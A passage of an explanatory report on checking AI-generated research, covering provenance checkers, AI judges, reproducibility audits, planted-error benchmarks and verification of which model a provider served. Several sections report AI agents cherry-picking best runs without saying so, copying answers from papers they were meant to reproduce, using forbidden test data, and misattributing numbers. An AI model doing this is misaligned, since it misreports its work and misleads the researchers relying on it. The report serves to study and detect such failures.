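This also makes the four-in-five estimate less certain. An invented number would probably turn up somewhere in the agent's files too, and the annotators could then have counted it as coming from the wrong source. In one published example, they matched an overhead factor of 1.57 to a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence. The score of 0.9992 is a more convincing case of misattribution because it measures the same quantity in the same study. The true share of misattributed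 numbers could therefore be lower than four in five, although nothing in the evidence suggests that outright invention was common.

### A checker that looks for the source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tries to establish provenance instead of merely finding a matching value. It contains no language model, and always gives the same verdict on the same files. It works as follows:

1. It extracts the numbers from the paper, apart from whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. It also records the words around each number or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
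2. It collects every value in the result files, together with its label. It ignores the agent's notes, code and drafts, because a number in a draft is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It finds the values that would round to the number in the paper, and sets aside those in large dumps of raw data.
4. It scores how well the label of each remaining value fits the words in the paper.
5. It repeats the scoring with ten slightly different numbers. If any of them scores as well as the real one, the match may be a coincidence.

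The program certifies a number if its best match scores at least 0.12 and scores higher than all ten alternatives. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(*a* × *b*), where *a* is the number of distinct words in the label and the paper's wording combined, and *b* is the number in the paper's wording alone. Suppose the paper's wording has nine relevant words and a label has four, and they share three. There are ten distinct words, so the score is 3/√(10 × 9), or 0.32. If they share only one word, there are twelve distinct words and the score is 1/√(12 × 9), or 0.10, which is below the 0.12 minimum.

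One paper reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 in a result file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", gave the match a score of 0.38, and certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. This value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify it. The annotators, who had not seen the program's verdicts, agreed with it in both cases.

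The program certified 85 numbers in the labelled sample, of which 78 were traceable (92% precision) and seven were false acceptances. Its main weakness is low coverage, as it certified only about 23% of the results in the papers that were not used during its development.

Of the 126 labelled results that the program did not certify, the annotators found a proper source for 80. Rejecting every uncertified result would therefore throw out 80 good numbers to get rid of 46 bad ones. The program often misses a good number because the sentence around it reports several results at once, so most of the words are unrelated to that number. It also does poorly on large tables of similar results, where the altered numbers fit as well as the real one.

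A language model given the same evidence as the annotators recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. The two work well together because their methods are so different. In the part of the sample that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

The program does not re-run anything, so its checks rely on the agent's own result files being correct. If an agent wrote a false result into a log under a suitable label, the program would certify it. Even an accurate log may come from a badly designed experiment.

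### Comparing the agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the program on 99 of the 135 submissions. Most of the 36 they left out had very large files. The program's results differ noticeably from the judge's for one agent, Claude Opus 5.5.

| Agent | Submissions that passed on integrity, out of 15 | Integrity questions passed | Numbers the program certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 76% |
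| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 17% |

The judge's traceability check consisted of only two or three questions per submission, so it was a spot check of the most prominent results. Claude Opus 5.5 may have reported those correctly and been careless with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis.

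The researchers also argue that the large gap between the two OpenAI agents and the others reflects how traceable the numbers are, not how easily the program can read the files, but this is doubtful. In the labelled sample, the program found only about a third of the traceable numbers, after correcting for how the sample was chosen. At that rate, it could not have certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers even if all of them were traceable. The program must therefore work much better on some agents' files than on others, and an agent that labels its results clearly will look better than an equally accurate agent that does not. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also comes from only four submissions.

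### A more lenient judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the most successful agent, so it could have favoured its own work. To see how much the verdicts depended on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade the integrity of 30 of the submissions using the same questions.

The original judge had passed 6 of the 30 submissions, and the new judge, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 12. It passed seven that the original judge had failed, and failed one that the original had passed. On individual questions, its failure rate was only 5.4 percentage points lower on average. But one failed question is enough to fail a submission, so a small difference in leniency can double the pass rate.

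Both judges ranked the three groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last. This is some evidence against favouritism by GPT-6 Astra, since a judge from a rival company also put OpenAI's agents first. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to tell whether this was more than chance. Nobody has established which judge was right about the submissions they disagreed on. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so their disagreements may not be entirely due to the models.

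A pass rate from an AI judge therefore means little without the judge's name. Rerunning the same judge does not solve the problem, because it can repeat its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's four answers all agreed on 90% of the questions, but those answers could still be wrong.

### Statements about data, literature and meaning

Numbers are the easiest part of a research paper to recompute. *Kosmos* (2025) describes an AI scientist from the company Edison Scientific and evaluates more than the numbers in its reports. Experts marked each statement in a sample from the reports as supported, refuted or unsure. The statements covered data analysis, literature review and interpretation.

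Each type of claim needs a different check. Suppose a report says that hospital patients who took a certain drug went home two days earlier than those who did not. An expert can check this by rerunning the analysis on the same data. If the report adds that an earlier trial found the same effect, the expert has to read the trial. But if it concludes that the drug speeds up recovery, neither check is enough. Doctors may have given the drug mainly to patients who were already less ill, in which case the two-day difference would reproduce but the conclusion would still be wrong. A single accuracy figure for the whole report can hide such an error, because a report with many routine calculations may score well even if its main conclusion is wrong.

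When an expert was unsure because a statement was badly worded or incomplete, the *Kosmos* researchers clarified it or supplied more information, then asked for a definite verdict. This is a sensible way to check whether the underlying claim is right, but it means the experts sometimes judged a clearer statement than the one an ordinary reader of the report would see.

### Discarded runs

A paper can mislead even when every number in it is correct, comes from the right run and reproduces exactly, because the agent left out other runs. This happened in InnovationEval, which tests whether AI agents can discover a new machine-learning technique. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, explain that the agents had to match the gains from a method in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. People had recently published the method, and the models had never seen it. The agents' best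 efforts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, some agents made their results look better than they were by doing many almost identical training runs and submitting the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Once the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

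A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose accuracy averages 70% with or without a new technique, and random variation between runs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of 20 runs will then reach about 71.9% on average. An agent can report that run with its correct seed, and anyone who re-runs the program with that seed will get the same accuracy.

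Choosing the best run separately for each dataset inflates the reported gain further. With five datasets, the agent can report an average gain of 1.9 points, even though no single run did nearly that well on all five. The run with the highest average across the five datasets, out of 20, would typically show a gain of about 0.8 points.

Repeating the chosen run can't expose this because the choice itself is misleading. Running the program with new seeds can, since accuracy will fall back to about 70%. In the National Academies' terms, the result is reproducible but not replicable. Another remedy is to require a plan written before the first run and a record of every run. *Into the Unknown* asked for such plans, but 128 of its 135 submissions had inadequate files or records. Its judge recorded a failure on only 5% of the questions about selective reporting. Selective reporting may have been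 rare, or the judge may have missed it.

### Checking the code as well as the result

Re-running a program also cannot show that it does what the paper describes. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing system called ReAgent. It first extracts an audited paper's claims about methods, data and settings, and looks for the code that should implement each one. It then runs the experiments and compares the output with the reported results. ReAgent may fix small problems such as a wrong file path, but may not change the method.

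Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on papers and code from AutoSOTA, an automated system for machine-learning research. They had to exclude 92 of AutoSOTA's 188 projects, mostly because data or trained models were missing. They audited the other 96 by hand to establish the right answers, using AI to help find possible problems.

The code reproduced the reported results in 33 of the 96 projects, but in eight of those 33 it did not match the paper's description. A check that only compared results would have passed all eight. ReAgent caught seven of them by reading the code. In another project, the paper attributed an improvement to one way of adding information to a model, but the code used a different one. The program ran normally, so executing it would not have revealed the discrepancy.

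A failed run also does not necessarily mean that a paper's result is false. One paper reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent obtained only 30.66. A file that should have contained a trained model contained a web page instead, so part of the method could not run. ReAgent recorded the check as blocked rather than marking the result as false.

ReAgent reached the right verdict on both the code and the results for 71% of the projects. OpenAI's programming agent Codex, using the same underlying model, did so for 35%. ReAgent still raised many false alarms. Its published accuracy and recall imply that it flagged 39 projects for mismatches between paper and code, 16 of them wrongly. It found 23 of the 28 projects with real mismatches. This makes it useful for deciding which papers a person should examine, but its verdict alone is not a good reason to reject one. All the projects came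 from a single research system, so ReAgent may perform differently on others.

### Research that keeps its own records

As with the excluded AutoSOTA projects, an auditor often finds no definite error but also too little evidence to confirm the claim. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens across four AI research systems, including their own, Xcientist. For each claim they examined, they asked whether the cited source supported the idea, whether the agent had implemented the idea it described, or whether the experiments supported the conclusion.

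In 344 such checks across the three other systems, they confirmed only 14 mismatches, but in another 172, half the total, the records were not good enough to decide. For Xcientist, which records the source of each idea and the tests it must pass, they confirmed 3 mismatches in 362 checks and could not decide 26. Xcientist's developers ran the comparison and had built the system to keep these records, so its better results are unsurprising. Still, going by these figures, better record-keeping would probably resolve far more doubtful claims than better methods of detecting lies.

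*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint after every action. Separate AI programs called audit agents can search these checkpoints, trace a claim to its evidence and repeat an analysis.

The researchers tested the audit agents on 50 claims from a project on classifying stars, after altering 25 of the claims to exaggerate the results. They measured performance with the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if an auditor flags every altered claim and no others. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the record of the research and 0.268 with only the report, so its ability to find errors came mostly from access to that record.

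Auditors did less well on Kosmos's records, even though Kosmos also keeps the notebooks behind its work. When the researchers raised a data coverage figure in one claim from 44.3% to 58.7%, only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true figure instead of stating it. In a test using an ordinary coding agent's records, the researchers deleted the report's warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. All three auditors missed the deletion. A missing warning is harder to catch than a false number because it leaves nothing in the report to check against the records.

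Queen and colleagues then tested whether audit agents help people. Eight reviewers had an hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted in a paper. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The four who also had an audit agent and the checkpoints found an average of 3.5. With so few reviewers, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The test also used errors that contradicted the records, so it is weaker evidence about mistakes in the research itself, which would appear in both the paper and the records.

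The audit agents did find one serious problem that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent was building a model to predict the effects of changes in proteins, and the researchers had told it not to use the test data. An audit agent traced some of DiscoveryAgent's stored predictions to a download of that data and identified the round of research in which this had happened. The researchers blocked access to the data and resumed the work from the checkpoint at the end of round 5. Repeating the original run would not have revealed the problem, because a model that has seen the test answers will get the same inflated score every time.

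## Published studies re-run by AI systems, and how reliable the re-running is

AI systems can re-run human research as well as their own if the researchers have shared their data and code. Economists often do, because several of their journals require it. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used a language model to re-run 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

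A replication package is the data and code that authors publish with an article so that others can repeat its calculations. Packages vary widely in their software, folder structure and documentation, as *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) points out, so a researcher may need a lot of time just to get one running.

The workflow first tries to reproduce the original calculations, compares its results with the published ones, and tests how much they depend on small parts of the data. It then looks for a better way to do the same calculations, and in 496 articles it made one more than ten times as fast without losing accuracy. Finally, it looks for ways to extend the analysis without changing the article's assumptions, and developed an extension for 923 articles. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which does not endorse the results.

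The 78% figure counts articles with at least one mismatch, so it does not show that most of them reach wrong conclusions. A mismatch can be as serious as a missing minus sign or as trivial as a wrong digit in an appendix table, and long articles have many chances to contain one. If every article reported 200 numbers, and each number had an independent 0.75% chance of not matching, about 78% of articles would have at least one mismatch. Some mismatches may also come from errors in the workflow. Schwartz and colleagues treat reproduction partly as a test of whether the workflow interpreted the original code correctly.

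Other studies give a much better impression of published work. *Scaling Reproducibility* used an AI workflow to re-run political science papers and compare the main estimates in their regression tables. Of the 251 papers with accessible packages, 237 (94.4%) reproduced fully. The difference in results probably reflects what each project compared more than the quality of the two fields.

### Machine-learning papers and the price of computing

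AI researchers also publish code, but it is often incomplete. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues examined 100 random papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their system, AuditOwl, compares a paper's claims with its code, and a separate AI pass then tries to refute each finding. AuditOwl flagged 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, and rated 388 of them high or medium severity. It found code to produce every traced result in only 8% of papers.

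Eleven machine-learning researchers evaluated 120 of AuditOwl's findings. They judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. These rates are low, but they don't measure how many problems AuditOwl missed.

AuditOwl mostly reads code and runs small checks, which can be far less expensive than repeating the experiments in full. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports on a project by SAI, an organisation co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago. In July 2026 SAI reviewed all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and finished re-running 105 of them. Only eight of the 105 had more than 80% of their claims reproduced.

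In the median paper, just under 30% of the claims were reproduced. When SAI left out experiments that did not run, stopped early or needed more powerful hardware, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. Some of the remaining failures were clear errors. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), but 6.31% had been trained in the released model. Four papers relied on AI models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

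SAI estimated that a complete re-run would cost a median of about $8,900 per paper at Google Cloud's listed prices. The estimate was over $100,000 each for 17 papers, and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. By comparison, a human re-run of an economics paper costs about $365 on average. An AI agent can save most of the labour of a re-run, but not the computing time that the experiment needs.

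### When the re-run is wrong

In a 19-day event organised around the same ICML conference, 1,221 people used coding agents to re-run 2,226 papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 266 papers reproduced fully and that 23% had at least one claim that a team falsified or contested. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, probably because at least one team was wrong or because the teams tested different things.

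Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) report in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that the organisers had to withdraw one accusation because the re-run had compared running times in different units. The paper also describes a benchmark in which agents that lacked the necessary materials sometimes copied the answer from the paper they were meant to reproduce. This is especially bad for a recomputation check, because a copied number always matches.

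Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) prevent this kind of copying by never showing their agents the paper, its code or its results. The agents receive only the data and a structured description of the methods, and write their own code. A separate program then compares the results using fixed rules. This makes a match much stronger evidence, but a mismatch is harder to interpret because the description may have left out a detail the agent needed.

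Dong, Zhang and Zheng dealt with ambiguous failures by asking the papers' authors. At a small conference, authors filled in a checklist that told the agent which results their code should reproduce and what might prevent it. The agent then checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers. It failed to reproduce 85 of them, but 68 of those failures required nothing from the authors, for example because the data were private or the full experiment would take too long to run. Three of the 48 successful checks still revealed something that needed explaining or fixing. After human review, the organisers raised 20 issues and eventually closed them all, though some results remained unverified.

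*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) gives a rare count of mistakes made by the re-running agents. The agents rebuilt the analyses of a little over 300 papers, and auditors checked the results. The first audit found errors in the agents' work on 49 papers that made the new estimates unreliable, and serious issues affecting part of the analysis for 186. After repeated corrections, the agents' work on 13 papers still had unresolved problems that could change an estimate.

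For 271 papers, the agents' estimate was not close to the published one. The auditor found that the agents had made significant mistakes on 24 of these papers, and 14 of the 24 matched after corrections. Without the audit, the agents' mistakes would have made those 14 papers look irreproducible.

### A trial of human and AI teams

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, compared human and AI checkers in a randomised experiment. They divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a published social science article and its replication package. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and propose further tests of the findings.

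Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the article or look at the code and data themselves. The organisers had already reproduced the selected results with only minor adjustments, so every team had a working package.

| Type of team | Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
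|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 33 | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 35 | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 35 | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

AI-assisted teams reproduced the results about as often as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors, which were errors that could affect the article's claims, such as a mistake in constructing a key variable. The assisted teams may have relied on ChatGPT too much. Those that used it least tended to find fewer errors than the other assisted teams, but that comparison was too small to show whether overreliance was the cause.

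The 37% figure is a poor guide to what AI can do today. The trial took place between February and November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now more than two years old. People passed files and error messages back and forth with ChatGPT, whereas current agents can run and correct code themselves.

Reproducing a study's results does not show that the study is free of errors. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports that over 85% of results from 110 economics and political science papers reproduced, yet about 25% of the studies had coding errors beyond minor problems such as missing software.

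### Calibrating the checker

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes testing AI checkers the way laboratories test measuring instruments, on samples whose values they already know. The tester takes a case known to be correct and makes a copy with exactly one fact changed. A good checker should accept the original and flag the altered copy.

Such tests measure recall, the share of real errors that the checker finds, and precision, the share of flagged items that are real errors. A checker could get perfect recall by flagging everything, so a recall figure means little without precision or the rate at which the checker flags correct work.

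In a very small pilot on organic chemistry, Lavinda found that a chatbot initially caught three of five alterations, and caught the other two after being told that a teaching assistant had found something wrong. In one of these two cases, it recognised that a quantity had the wrong unit but kept a conclusion that no longer held at the corrected scale, so a checker that can spot an error may still be unable to repair it.

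Economists at the University of Zurich ran a much larger test. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) classifies errors in studies of public policy and measures how reliably AI systems detect them. When a paper contained a single planted error, the first "reasoning" models, in early 2025, found it about 30% of the time. By February 2026 the best models found it five times in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found it 99% of the time. The price of the cheapest checker that could find half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

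Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with the earlier Codex 5.5, so the 99% has no matching precision figure. Recall also falls when a paper contains several errors, which may be normal for AI-written papers. The Zurich verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 AI-written papers and declared none error-free, according to an *Economist* article quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026). The models' stated confidence is not yet reliable enough to decide which papers can skip human review.

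For comparison, *The Economist* had the company Refine check 100 papers that top economics journals had recently accepted. Several AI models flagged 4,158 issues, and a human reviewer looked over the serious ones. One paper in ten contained a grave error. The two exercises used different methods, so the difference between 84% and 10% is only rough evidence that the human papers were better.

Checkers do much worse in some other tests. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one flaw in each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and asked four models to review them. The models detected between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. They recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the original articles. One model did so every time, so its recommendation carries no information.

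Detection depends heavily on the choice of model. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, describes a test with 357 planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, where detection rates differed by 50 percentage points between leading models. Detection also depends on the kind of error, and real papers contain mistakes that no tester thought to plant. In a 2025 benchmark of real errors serious enough to need a published correction, no model found more than 21.1% of them, and at most 6.1% of the errors any model reported were correct identifications. Those models were from about the same period as the ones that scored 30% in the Zurich test, so the results are little guide to current recall, but they show how low precision can be when the errors are real.

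### What determines how much a checker finds

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Zhaohe Dong (2026) investigated why results differ so much from one checker to another. Dong preregistered the studies, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before running the models. The checker was an AI model from a different company than the model that wrote the work.

The first study used short programs that had passed the tests their author could see. Some of the programs then failed hidden tests. A single reading by the checker caught 10.7% of these. Eight readings caught 30%, but also flagged 16% of the correct programs. Twenty readings by three families of models caught 48.2% and flagged 36% of the correct programs.

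The instructions can matter as much as the number of readings. In a study of scientific code, each program carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the task description began with the whole problem, the checker flagged some correct programs for not solving all of it. A description that focused on the single step nearly halved the flags on correct code, but the checker also caught fewer defects.

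The last column below applies these rates to a hypothetical collection in which one program in five is defective:

| What the checker read | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 32% |
| Short programs, 20 readings by three families | 48.2% | 36.0% | 25% |
| Scientific code, whole problem as the task, 8 readings | 87.7% | 68.7% | 24% |
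| Scientific code, single step as the task, 8 readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 34% |

A program picked at random has a 20% chance of being defective, and a flag raises that chance only to between 24% and 34%. Flags from the checker with the highest recall raise it the least.

Two AI raters reviewed the 57 defective short programs that none of the first three families flagged. They judged that in 44 cases the instructions had never settled what the program should do, so nobody could have found those errors by comparing the program with its instructions.

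Dong also tested reports of scientific results. In 49 of them, the report, results file and log contradicted one another. In another 25, Dong wrote the same false number into all three. An ordinary program that traced each number to its source caught all 49 contradictions but none of the 25 consistent fabrications. The AI checker caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out from the code what the result should have been.

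Re-running the programs also exposed fabrications, because the comparison did not use the false logs. It missed only four faults, all in results so close to zero that the change fell within the allowed rounding difference. The AI checker can sometimes notice a false result without running anything, but only if the calculation is simple enough to work out by reading.

The AI checker also flagged 12 of the 74 supposedly correct reports. Dong read these objections and found that eight were right, because the reports contained unintended mistakes. A tester who counts every such flag as a false alarm will underestimate a good checker.

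In a similar test with 140 faulty data tables, an ordinary validation program caught 92, the AI checker caught 65, and together they caught 112. The AI checker missed every table with duplicated rows, which a program can find easily. But it detected that three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometres, so someone must have mixed up the units.

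### Same data, different answers

Even a perfect re-run repeats the original researchers' choices of data, statistical model and exclusions. Others might reasonably have chosen differently, as the reanalyses described by the Center for Open Science illustrate. Gao and Xiao (2026) mention in *When AI Analysts Disagree* an earlier study in which 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about social policy with the same data and disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative.

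Gao and Xiao gave a similar task to 150 AI agents. Each had to test six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund between 2015 and 2024. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while a comparable study with 164 human teams had taken the equivalent of 27 years of work.

The agents' estimates of how fast trading volume had grown also varied widely, and 95% of the variation came from whether they measured volume in dollars or in shares. If 80 million shares trade each day and the price doubles from $200 to $400, volume doubles in dollars but stays the same in shares. Both calculations are correct, and re-running either would reproduce its answer exactly.

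Written reviews by other AI models barely reduced the disagreement. The agents came much closer to agreement only after they saw the five highest-rated reports, mainly because they imitated those reports, so their agreement was poor evidence that they had found the right answer. In early trials, some agents found and copied other agents' results, so Gao and Xiao had to keep them in isolated environments.

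A better use of cheap AI labour is multiverse analysis, which tries every reasonable combination of analytical choices and checks whether the conclusion holds. The work grows quickly, since ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations. In Gao and Xiao's version, one agent lists the possible choices and another rejects unsound ones before anyone has seen a result. A third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviews the code.

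They applied this method to ten published studies, at a cost of tens of dollars per study. It reproduced the original estimates in all ten, so an ordinary re-run would have found nothing wrong. In one study, however, only 22% of the valid combinations gave an effect in the published direction, and none of those effects was statistically significant. In another, all the combinations gave effects in the same direction, but only 30% were significant.

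Excluding data can matter just as much. Schwartz and colleagues tested how removing a single unit of data, such as one person or country, affected the analyses in 1,908 economics articles. In 963 of them, this more than doubled at least one reported estimate or reversed its sign. Some of these changes may be unimportant, because an estimate close to zero can double without becoming large.

A multiverse analysis also depends on judging which choices are reasonable. In three of Gao and Xiao's ten studies, the validating agent rejected the original authors' main choice as invalid. If the agent was wrong, its verdict on the conclusion may also be wrong, even if the other agents did the calculations correctly.

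## Re-running a language model to confirm which model produced an answer

A test result such as Codex 5.6 Sol's 99% detection of planted errors is useful only to someone who is actually using that model. Customers usually can't tell, because they just send a prompt to the company that runs the model, known as a provider, and get text back. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a provider can increase its profit by secretly substituting a cheaper model, an older version or a heavily compressed copy. The paper cites an earlier study of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, which found that the output of 11 was statistically incompatible with the models Meta had released.

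A recomputation check can test whether a particular model, with particular settings, produced a particular text. The checker runs the model again on the same prompt, which requires a copy of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

### How a model picks each word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary on how well that token would continue the text. A sampling program then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The program appends that token to the text, and the process repeats.

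Suppose the text so far is "My favourite pet is a", and these are the leading candidates:

| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| cat | 4.6 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| newt | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

The program picks "cat". A setting called the temperature multiplies the random numbers, so a higher temperature makes unusual choices more common. At temperature 0 the random numbers have no effect, and the program picks "dog".

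The random numbers depend only on the seed, so a second party with the weights, prompt, settings and seed should get exactly the same text.

### Why the same prompt can give different text

In practice the text often differs, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does so many additions that their order can still affect the scores.

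*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why the order changes. The main cause is the varying number of requests from other customers. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and the GPU may split up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Customers can't see or control how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. Many people had blamed the processors inside a GPU, which work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order, but a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gives identical results every time.

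The company measured the effect by giving the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct answers. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". After that, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

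The two continuations must have had almost equal scores, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to swap them. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so a single swap can change the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found this problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the chain of thought and affect accuracy. Changing the number or type of GPUs can have the same effect.

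Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU programs to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the usual software generated 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted this remedy. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for deterministic output could slow down every other request in its batch, cutting the server's total output by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why people use deterministic inference mainly for debugging and verification. *Vosti* (2026) points out that, besides the GPU programs, the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results must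 behave consistently.

### Measuring the difference

Even with the remedy, a checker whose GPUs or software differ from an honest provider's may generate different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that allows for such differences.

DiFR has the checker follow the provider's text token by token instead of generating a second answer and comparing the two. At each position, the checker's copy of the model scores the possible next tokens, given the provider's text up to that point. The checker adds the random numbers from the agreed seed to these scores to find which token it would have picked. Comparing finished answers works poorly because once one has "Queens" where the other has "New York City", the remaining words no longer line up, even if the same model wrote both. When the checker follows the provider's text, a swapped token counts as one disagreement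 instead of hundreds.

The checker already has the whole text, so the model can score every position in a single pass. Scoring often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation.

DiFR also measures the size of each disagreement. In the example about pets, the checker would pick "cat", with a total of 5.7. If the provider's text has "dog" instead, the gap is only 0.4, which rounding might explain. If it has "newt", the gap is 3.9, which is much more suspicious. The check caps very large gaps so that one strange token can't dominate the result. It then averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from runs known to be honest.

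A few tokens are not enough to confirm which model produced an answer, because most positions have only one plausible continuation. Karvonen and colleagues report that an honest provider and the checker generally pick the same token more than 98% of the time. But when they compressed the weights from 16 bits per number to 4, which makes a model cheaper to run, 92–93% of the tokens still matched. Even with the wrong seed, 76–85% matched.

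The table below shows how well the check distinguished honest output from altered output for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models the researchers tested. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The scores cover only thresholds at which the check wrongly flags at most 1% of honest samples.

| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
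|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressed the weights to 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressed the model's stored notes on earlier tokens to 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the paper's headline result, DiFR detects 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but with no limit on false alarms. With false alarms limited to 1%, near-perfect detection takes about 1,000 tokens for this model, or roughly 750 English words.

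The check missed the temperature change completely because the honest runs came from different types of GPU, and their normal variation hid it. When the provider and checker used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

A simpler measure, which averages how unlikely each of the provider's tokens is under the model, did detect the higher temperature on mixed hardware. But a dishonest provider can evade this measure by running a compressed model at a slightly lower temperature, which brings the average back to normal. DiFR still detects the compressed model in this case, so it makes sense to use both measures.

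At a 1% false-alarm rate, a customer who tested an honest provider every day would get three or four false alarms a year, so an alarm should lead to more tests before anyone makes an accusation.

Someone also has to decide which setups count as honest. When the researchers ran the uncompressed Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different software library, its output varied about as much as when they compressed its key-value cache. They excluded that library from the honest group in their main results. A customer who accepted the library would have to tolerate more variation, and would therefore miss some real changes.

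### Records from inside the model

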